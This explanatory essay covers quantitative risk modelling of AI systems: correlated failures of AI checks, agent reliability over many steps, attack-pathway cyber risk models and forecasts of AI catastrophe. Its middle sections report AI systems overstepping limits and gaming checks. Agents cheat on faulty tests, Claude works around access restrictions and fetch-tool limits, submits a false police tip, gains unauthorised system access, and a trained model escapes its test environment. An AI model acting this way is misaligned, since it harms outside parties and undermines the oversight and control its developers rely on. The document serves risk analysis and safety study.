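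In the row with the 4%, both miss rates are the same as before. Of every 1,000 harmful commands, 40 look harmless to both the check and the approver. The check misses those and 10 others, or 5%. The approver misses those and 160 others, or 20%. About 42 get past both, compared with the 10 expected if their misses were independent. If the company assumed independence, it could measure each safeguard perfectly and still underestimate how many commands get past both by a factor of four. The beta factor addresses this problem for pumps.

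The row on overruling depends on the office procedure. If the approver makes the final decision, an alarm from the check no longer stops a command by itself, so a deletion can happen even when the check works. Anthropic found a similar failure with the automated monitors it uses to flag flawed training tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

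A command could bypass both safeguards if, for example, it came from a script that the agent wrote earlier and that now runs on a schedule. The analyst has to add this route at an OR gate.

Backups change the top event from "the agent deletes live data" to "the company loses the data for good". If restoration fails 1% of the time, the probability falls from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million. But if the agent's permissions also cover the backups, and one deletion in ten destroys them too, the probability is about one in 900,000, roughly eleven times as high. As with the power cable in the pump example, the analyst finds this dependency by checking what the two boxes share.

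A *Bayesian network* can record such links. It is a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on whether others have happened. Jackson and colleagues favour its explicit treatment of dependence but note that experts struggle to give well-calibrated values for all the conditional probabilities.

### Do AI components fail together?

The 50% in the table is invented, but evidence suggests that language models do share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of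 the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Getting the check from a different company would help only a little. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller set of models and 7 points in the larger. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

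These results cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't directly give the chance that a check will miss an agent's mistake. Suppose the check answers the question itself, is wrong 20% of the time, and passes the agent's wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. It would miss 7% of the agent's mistakes if the two models' wrong answers matched at the chance rate, and 12% if they matched 60% of the time. With 60% agreement, the miss rate would reach 36% if the check were also wrong on 60% of the questions the agent gets wrong, which could happen when those questions are hard for every model. A miss rate of 50% is therefore plausible for a poor pairing, but the study doesn't show that it is typical.

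When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges, as expected, overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. This happened because the judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. Kim and colleagues advise testing each pair of model and judge against known answers. For the database agent, that means testing the check on harmful commands that the agent itself has produced.

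Adding more AI checks may also help less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible method would reject, so the difference isn't entirely due to shared errors.

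These models never communicated, but agents that work together can also influence one another, as Vaid (2026) showed in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the code tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or it could report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

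Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid found that the difference came from one sentence, given only to the teams, saying that any code that passed the tests they could see would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. A similar sentence in a company's standard prompt would be a common cause of cheating for every agent given that prompt, and an analyst who used the 7% from tests without it would underestimate the cheating rate by a factor of six.

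Vaid also reports that cheating spread between agents. After the first round, the record showed each agent its teammates' earlier code and whether it had been accepted, so agents could copy a cheat that had worked. If one agent in such a team reviews another's work, the reviewer's probability of failure can depend on what it has just read. An analyst can include this dependence in a tree as a conditional probability, but only after measuring the agents together.

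### A hundred steps at 99%

The figure of 0.001 was for a whole task, and an agent may need hundreds of steps to finish one. An evaluator could test single steps and multiply their success probabilities. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For a 99% chance, each step would have to succeed 99.99% of the time.

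The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of this in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord measures a task by the time *t* that a skilled person would need for it, and assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of that time. The success rate is then

2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the agent's half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Ord found that this roughly fitted results on software tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The model implies that reliability is expensive. An agent would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time only on tasks about one-seventieth as long.

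A later result fits Ord's formula less well. In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes. The formula would then give 80% success at about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The agent failed at short tasks more often than the formula predicts, and its success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. Estimates for long tasks have also become so imprecise that it would be hard to tell one curve from another. METR's first 50% estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours.

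The chance of success might fall more slowly than multiplying by 0.99 for each step implies, in part because an agent can notice a mistake and undo it. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in 1,000 ruins the task, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Ord suggested something similar to explain why people's success rates fell more slowly with task length than the agents' did.

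Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent succeeds on 99.9% of steps in nine tasks out of ten, and on 91% of steps in the tenth. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the agent will complete about 81% of 100-step tasks, because nearly all its failed steps are in the hard tasks. The same was true of the valve design that had to pass seven tests.

Multiplying probabilities across steps is more reasonable for irreversible harm. An agent can retry a mistyped query, but it can't recover a database after deleting the only copy. If each of 100 steps carries an independent one in 100,000 chance of such a deletion, the risk for the task is about one in 1,000, however good the agent is at recovering from its other mistakes.

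### What Anthropic found in October 2026

Being good at getting past obstacles raises an agent's success rate, but it can also cause trouble. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes Claude doing things on real websites and servers that it should not have done. Anthropic sorted the cases into four groups:

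- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool.

The company judged that the cases it had found had minimal effects in the real world.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them almost twelve weeks later. A count of harmful outcomes would have shown very little of this, and until Anthropic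 reported it, an observer who relied on complaints would have recorded a success. The tip was stopped by someone else's spam filter, a barrier that an analyst at Anthropic might well have left out of a tree.

The four groups become visible one level down, when the analyst looks at the tools, websites and restrictions involved. There they look like separate faults with separate repairs. But Anthropic described most of the behaviour as *persistence*, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This tendency makes Claude more likely to work around both the fetch tool's limits and the payment barrier, so a tree that treats the two as independent would omit their connection. An investigator could identify the tendency by comparing what the model did in different places, without seeing inside the network.

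Anthropic's accounts of its more serious security incidents earlier in the year go further back. In four of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of its hacking skills. All four tests came from one outside partner and had the same misconfiguration, as Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. The contributors that Anthropic named in its August and September accounts were at several levels:

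| Contributor | Where an investigator would find it |
| --- | --- |
| Internet connection left open by mistake | Configuration of the test environment |
| Too much reliance on that configuration as the only barrier | Design of the whole system |
| Prompt stating that there was no internet access | Wording of the instructions |
| Model explaining away signs that its targets were real | Record of the model's reasoning |
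| Training tasks that rewarded cheating | Training process, before the system existed |

Anthropic was still investigating the last two in August. To test the role of training, it trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before that training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This is fairly good evidence that such training can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused these particular incidents. An analyst who drew the system's boundary around the deployed agent would not have examined its training.

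The remedies also work at different levels. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Removing the access prevents harm to outside websites even if Anthropic has misidentified the cause of the behaviour.

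The incidents also show that a single failure rate for "the model" can be of little use, because the rate can vary so much with the conditions. After its first search missed one of the four security incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a much higher rate when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 35%.

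The two figures involve different models and somewhat different definitions of an incident. Most of the gap is probably because the model had no internet connection to misuse in a great many of the 481 million transcripts. An analyst who uses either figure for a basic event should therefore record the conditions alongside it, including the model's version, what it can access, which safeguards are on and whether it can complete its task without breaking a rule.

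## How do published risk models for frontier AI divide the problem, and how finely?

The owner of the database agent can test it to estimate how often it issues a harmful command. But testing an AI model alone can't show how much extra damage criminals would do with it, because that also depends on how many criminals use it, what they attempt and how well their victims defend themselves. Published risk models for frontier AI therefore treat the AI model as a single component and divide up the *risk pathway*, the sequence of steps from a source of risk, such as an AI capability, to a harm in the world. These risk models represent the AI's effect as *uplift*, the increase in a risk, or in one factor of it, that results from access to an AI system.

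The main proposals start from the characteristics of the AI system, a particular kind of attack, or a level of risk that society should not tolerate.

### Starting from the AI system

Wisakanto and colleagues, who argued that component failure rates are not enough to calculate the risk from a neural network, propose a systematic search for hazards. Their framework, *PRA for AI*, has four top-level categories:

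- capabilities, such as planning or recognising patterns
- domain knowledge, such as biology or human psychology
- affordances, which are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, such as access to other software
- impact domains, which are the parts of the world that could suffer harm

Each category has four more levels below it, down to individual hazards. These levels classify hazards but, unlike a fault tree, don't show how a hazard leads to harm. The upper levels are meant to be comprehensive, while the lowest contains only examples, to which assessors add the hazards of their own system. Because the categories can overlap, an assessor who misses a hazard in one place may find it in another, but adding up all the estimates would count overlapping hazards twice.

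Assessors look for hazards by taking one characteristic at a time, supposing that it reaches the highest level plausible for the system, and holding everything else fixed. For instance, they might suppose that a system's reasoning improves this much while its knowledge and access stay the same, and ask at what point it could manipulate people. This method shares a weakness with FMEA, which misses harmful combinations of individually harmless failures, so assessors also look for interactions between characteristics. They consider harm from competence as well as incompetence, since an AI system can do damage by carrying out a dangerous plan well.

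Assessors then trace pathways forwards from a characteristic of the system to the harms it could lead to, as in an event tree, and backwards from a harm to the characteristics that could enable it, as in a fault tree.

New kinds of harm have no historical record from which to calculate a precise probability, so assessors choose a broad band, which might span a factor of ten. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the formula that the framework suggests for likelihood:

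P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The assessor combines the likelihood with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, in a matrix with ten levels of risk.

If an assessor puts the three factors in the bands 0.1 to 1, 0.001 to 0.01, and 0.01 to 0.1, their product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. It would reach those extremes only if all three factors were at the same end of their bands, but the true value could easily fall outside any single tenfold band.

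A breakdown into three factors is very shallow. The last factor, the chance of harm given misuse, covers everything from the attacker's skill to the victim's defences. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately chose breadth over depth because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

### Starting from an attack

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, went for depth. Their method has six steps:

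1. Choose a few scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at each level of capability.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of total harm.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues developed their risk-modelling method using cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each scenario consists of an actor, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of each gave 560 combinations, which they reduced to nine scenarios, from phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages) by amateurs to espionage by states. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic combinations and near duplicates, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a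 noticeable difference.

Each scenario has four factors: the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. An attacker has to complete several steps, so the probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities for each step.

For example, suppose 100 actors each make 5 attempts a year, and an attempt has four steps with success probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. If each success does $2 million of damage, the expected damage is 100 × 5 × 0.06 × $2 million, or $60 million a year. The table shows what happens if AI adds ten percentage points to each step, and if it also raises the other three factors by a fifth:

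| | Without AI | Each step ten points higher | Other factors a fifth higher too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actors | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 6% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million | $2.4 million |
| Expected damage per year | $60 million | $126 million | $218 million |

No step becomes more than 25% more likely to succeed, and the other three factors rise by at most 20%, but the expected damage more than doubles in the middle column and reaches 3.6 times the baseline in the last. Errors compound in the same way. If AI had no effect and the experts overestimated the probability of every step by ten percentage points, they would report expected damage of $126 million when the correct figure was $60 million.

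### Where the numbers come from

Murray and colleagues base their estimates for the case without AI on past incidents, published statistics and expert review. There is hardly any direct evidence on uplift, so they use benchmarks as a stand-in. They tell an expert the hardest benchmark task that an imagined AI model can reliably solve, and the expert estimates the factor in a world where attackers have that model. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that links benchmark performance to the factor. When a new AI model comes out, the team can use its benchmark score to read the factor off the curve without asking the experts again.

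This means each extra factor adds a lot of work for the experts. The team's model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten factors, so each expert made 50 sets of estimates. Each set had a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. One such model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, even though the team doesn't ask about uplift for steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

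The team combines the answers using *Monte Carlo simulation*. Each run picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from a distribution fitted to that expert's answers, and calculates the total damage. This is repeated many times. Because each run uses only one expert, the simulation preserves any tendency of that expert to give high or low estimates across all factors.

The width of the experts' ranges affects the result as well as their best guesses. For quantities such as damage, the team uses a distribution whose average is

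(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

where *a* and *b* are the ends of the fitted range and *m* is the most likely value. If the most likely damage is $2 million but the range runs from $1 million to $9 million, the average is $3 million. The expected damage in the first column of the table would then be $90 million a year instead of $60 million.

### When not to split a step

Murray and colleagues favour finer detail partly because experts can answer a narrow question more easily than one that requires them to weigh many things at once. They add that benchmarks tend to measure narrow skills, which are easier to match to narrow steps, and that a detailed model can show which step holds attackers back, and so where a defence or further research would help most.

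Against this, an expert who estimates a broad step can draw on knowledge of how often attackers achieve it by any means. Splitting the step forces the team to name particular means, and it will miss some. Experts may also imagine different methods when they estimate different parts, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues therefore split a step until an expert can estimate it and the model covers the different ways in which AI might help, but they avoid a split in these cases:

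- The outcome of the new step would send the attack down a different path.
- The attack could succeed without the new step.
- An earlier step already covers the same way of failing.
- Choosing which parts to include would introduce more error than a broad estimate.

The last case typically arises when there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how it succeeds. The failure rate of the cooling pumps, for example, covered every cause of failure.

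The rule about different paths keeps the calculation simple but is more questionable. Rasmussen's team added event trees to the Reactor Safety Study because the path of an accident depended on which safety systems had worked. Similarly, an attacker who fails at one approach may try another, and a model with one fixed path can represent that only if experts allow for it in their estimates.

The team took the steps in its cyber models from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' behaviour into 14 objectives and lists methods of achieving each. It mainly modelled objectives, and divided them into methods only where AI would help with some methods much more than others. It usually did not divide them for the most capable attackers, whose methods are often unknown. The level of detail therefore varies with what experts can know, as it did in the Reactor Safety Study.

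### Setting the unknown to zero

When the team does split a step into alternatives, it combines them with an OR gate. If an attacker can try two independent methods, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6

If the attacker can only try one, the team uses a "choice" gate, and the probability can't be higher than 0.5.

Such gates normally include a *leak term*, the probability that the event happens in a way the model doesn't describe. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. This is like giving the "other" row in Kaplan and Garrick's table of scenarios a probability of zero. Even the students whose fault tree lacked the starting and ignition systems assigned 14% to "all other problems".

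The effect of a missing route depends on where it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker completes the first step by some unlisted method. The probability of that step rises from 0.6 to 0.64, and the expected damage rises from $60 million to $64 million. Now suppose instead that an attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding by a route that bypasses all four steps. The overall chance of success rises from 6% to 7.9%, and the expected damage rises to $79 million. Leaving a step undivided reduces the first kind of error, because the expert's estimate can cover unlisted methods, but it doesn't account for routes that bypass the steps altogether.

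The method also makes assumptions about independence. Experts estimate each step's probability of success assuming the previous step succeeded. That is enough in principle, because a failure at any step ends the attack, but the experts have to remember what the earlier successes imply. An attacker who has completed three difficult steps is probably skilled, so an expert who pictures an average attacker at the fourth will underestimate that step and make the product too low. The valve design that had to pass seven tests raised the same problem. The team could have represented the attacker's skill as a shared cause, but relied mainly on the benchmark score to account for links between steps.

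Murray and colleagues also don't model the link between the number of actors and the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. This omission may be fairly minor. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 6% or 12.6%, and the number of actors is equally likely to be 100 or 150. If the two are independent, the expected damage is $116 million. If the higher values always occur together, it is about $125 million, or 7% more. The link matters more for the worst case, whose probability doubles from 25% to 50%.

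### What the nine cyber models found

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated uplift for only one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of security expert, and one human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

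In seven of the nine scenarios, expected annual damage was higher with the AI models of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. Total risk was higher still when the team assumed an AI model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks it used. The team had kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help, which weakens these results as evidence of uplift.

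Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the AI estimators predicted that AI tools of the time would hinder such capable attackers. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. In the damage example, narrowing the range from $1–9 million to $1.5–2.5 million would cut the average from $3 million to $2 million, even though the best guess stays at $2 million. So part of the apparent fall in risk may come from how the AI estimators expressed their uncertainty.

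The team also calculated each factor's share of the change in risk, which depends on the logarithm of that factor's increase because the factors multiply. In the last column of the table above, the chance of success accounts for 58% of the increase and the other three factors for 14% each. Across the nine models, no factor consistently contributed the most, and the number of attempts per actor never did with the AI of the time. A model with a single factor for "attacks get worse" would not have shown these differences.

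The ransomware model allows a comparison of human and AI estimates. The AI estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. The AI estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors or the damage, were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in a model were 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. In Murray and colleagues' results, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI estimate. They accept that their AI-based results may be systematically too low, which would affect eight of the nine models.

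Neither the AI estimators nor the human experts were fully consistent. The AI estimators sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, even though the hypothetical AI model could do both. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same estimate at every level of AI capability.

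Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which defences to prioritise. Even comparisons need care if the width of a range can help turn an increase in risk into a decrease.

### Starting from a threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts with a statement of what would be intolerable and breaks it into variables that can be measured or estimated. Its sample threshold is roughly that AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope, or shifts the threat landscape dramatically. For phishing, the variables include how convincing the messages are, how well attackers choose targets, how much of the work they automate and how well countermeasures work.

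The variables become the nodes of a Bayesian network, and each node has a few possible states. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new AI model writes fraudulent messages as well as an expert. Fraud has a 50% chance of rising sharply next year if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a sharp rise is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. If tests show that the model has the skill, that chance goes up to 50%. The network also works in reverse, so if fraud rises sharply before anyone has tested the model, the probability that the model has the skill goes up from 30% to 0.15/0.22, or 68%.

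Jackson and colleagues prefer this approach to fault trees, whose structure they consider too static for AI. An analyst can put new numbers into a fault tree, but needs extra calculations to reason backwards from an outcome to its causes. Jackson and colleagues also say that Monte Carlo simulation usually needs established historical data. This objection is weaker, because SaferAI's simulations mostly use expert estimates. SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network, but a simplified one that multiplies the probabilities of the steps in an attack. It can't show how the success of one step changes the probability of another, which is the kind of question Jackson and colleagues want to answer.

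In Jackson and colleagues' phishing network, this flexibility requires many inputs. The node for the increase in phishing caused by AI has four states. If three other nodes with four states each influence it, experts must give a set of probabilities for each of 64 combinations. With five such nodes, there are 1,024 combinations. Jackson and colleagues expect early networks to be small or medium-sized and used for narrow questions. They present their phishing network as an illustration, not an estimate of risk.

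The available evidence also doesn't match the nodes closely. In one cited experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in a fully automated phishing message, about the same as for messages written by human experts and far more than the 12% for traditional ones. This result helps estimate the node for how convincing the messages are, but it doesn't show how many clicks lead to a loss. An industry group counted about four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020, but the count doesn't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

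### More parts, more pairs

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the conclusions of a workshop of 22 experts on AI risk modelling. People who developed each of the three approaches helped write the paper, so in questioning detailed models they are partly questioning their own work.

The number of possible links between parameters grows much faster than the number of parameters. A model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs, and one with 10, such as SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies, has 45. Most current risk models assume that the parameters are independent, but an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others too. Modelling the links would require more estimates, which might be too uncertain to be useful.

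Many participants doubted that the available data justified more complexity. A detailed model can give a false impression of accuracy when its result depends heavily on poorly supported guesses. A simpler model may be more stable and easier to interpret, and may be enough if the aim is to get the order of magnitude right.

The experts also worried that a set of scenarios may include only part of the possible harm. Its total may then be a lower bound on the risk, which can help to compare defences but can't show that a system is safe. The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high. SaferAI's estimates might be too high, because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders don't respond with new defences. But its zero leak terms and its limited treatment of rare, extremely costly attacks lower the estimates,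 so the net effect is unclear.

The workshop's participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models. A model for deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold may need a different structure from one for choosing between defences. Separate models of the same risk can also be used to check each other. Similar results should increase confidence, and differences may reveal which assumption matters most. For some decisions, it is enough for two models to identify the same defence as the one that would reduce annual damage most, even if their estimates of that damage differ.

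But agreement between risk models is reassuring only if they don't share the same mistakes. The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were written separately, yet some still failed on the same inputs. AI risk models draw on the same benchmarks and on a small pool of experts who know both AI and the field in question. Murray and colleagues point out that if testers fail to bring out everything an AI model can do, or the AI model deliberately underperforms, the scores will be too low, and so will every risk estimate based on them. They expect the probability of this to matter more than any other parameter.

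### Checking the estimates

The usual test of a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened. Jackson and colleagues say AI risk modelling lacks such a test because the catastrophes in question haven't occurred and records of near misses are poor. So far, checks have mostly tested whether the estimates are consistent and whether experts find them plausible.

Murray and colleagues planted errors, with false justifications, in three of the twelve probabilities that one expert was reviewing. The expert objected to all three. This shows that the expert was paying attention, but such a test can't reveal a mistake that the expert and the team share. The team also compared the answers that the AI estimators gave when using two different benchmarks of similar skills. The answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, which is evidence that the estimators are consistent but not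 that they are accurate.

Murray and colleagues checked whether the human experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly did. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the group's average was right.

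Jackson and colleagues suggest adapting validity tests from psychology for Bayesian networks. Analysts would check whether the structure fits established models of attacks, whether important variables are missing, whether the results agree with other measures of risk, and whether the network would have predicted new incidents from earlier data. The check for missing variables has the same limitation as the comparisons of STPA and FMEA, since reviewers can only notice omissions that somebody thinks of.

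Parts of a risk model are easier to test than the whole. In an *uplift study*, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI model. An analyst can use the risk model to predict the difference and then compare the prediction with the result. Murray and colleagues hope to register such predictions in advance. This would test single steps, but not the risk model's estimate of the number of attackers or its assumptions about how the steps combine.

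Cybercrime is common enough to allow some tests of those other factors too. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in the number of ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. Its absence would count against the model, although better defences could also hide it. It will be hard to tell how much of any rise AI caused, because AI capabilities and criminals' methods are both changing quickly.

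## What do whole-outcome estimates of AI risk offer, and how do they compare?

SaferAI's nine cyber models leave out most of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and a longer list would still leave out some. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving one probability for a catastrophe by any route. Such a black-box estimate has to rest on judgment, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to count.

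### Experts and AI models as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, puts questions of this kind to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. In May and June 2026, the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, within five years.

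In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models forecast much the same event. It uses the four highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, with only one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The models repeat this every week, and the headline figure is the median of their four forecasts.

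The launch post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives both sets of forecasts:

| Deadline | AI catastrophe: experts | AI catastrophe: AIRO | Any catastrophe: experts | Any catastrophe: AIRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within 12 months | – | 0.01% | – | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% | – | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 6% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 5% | 12.3% | 10% | 19% |

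The four models' forecasts for the probability of an AI catastrophe for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median has probably changed since the launch, because *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) put it at less than 5% in October.

AIRO's figures imply a risk of about 0.01% in the first year, 0.14% a year from then until the end of 2030, 0.28% a year until 2050 and 0.13% a year for the rest of the century. In the models' forecasts, the danger apparently grows quickly and then eases, but a single probability doesn't show why.

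Forecasters can reveal a little more by answering under different assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%, a twelvefold difference. This decomposition is very shallow, since it conditions only on the pace of progress and doesn't describe how a catastrophe would follow.

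### How accurate are these forecasters?

AIRO's case for using AI models rests mainly on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 several AI systems became statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions to guide its research, so even a whole-outcome forecast can involve some decomposition.

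Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The firm sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although teams do better. GPT-4.5 had also produced forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, which suggests it copied them. The institute acknowledges that its human baseline is old and has planned a new round. In separate contests on the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters scored higher than the bots in all four quarters up to mid-2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the professionals still lead individual bots.

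A larger problem is that these contests hardly test very small probabilities. If an event has a true probability of 5% and a forecaster says 0.5%, the tenfold error worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.002, less than a quarter of the improvement that Bosse and colleagues got from sub-questions. A model could therefore match the superforecasters on ForecastBench and still be wrong by a factor of ten about catastrophes.

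The four models also come from just two companies, and models from the same company tend to make similar mistakes. They may have read LEAP's published forecasts while searching the web. Agreement among them, or between them and the experts, is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters.

### Twenty-four risks, one at a time

A survey led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland produced much higher numbers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk, from toxic content to weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

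For each risk category they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Assuming organisations and governments added no new measures against AI risk, the experts gave 18 of the 24 categories an average chance of catastrophic harm of at least 10%. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Assuming "pragmatic" measures, the average stayed above 10% for five categories and was at least 5% for all 24.

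If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85

or 85% by 2030, nearly 300 times the LEAP experts' 0.3%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading. They did not ask for the joint probability, and they think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

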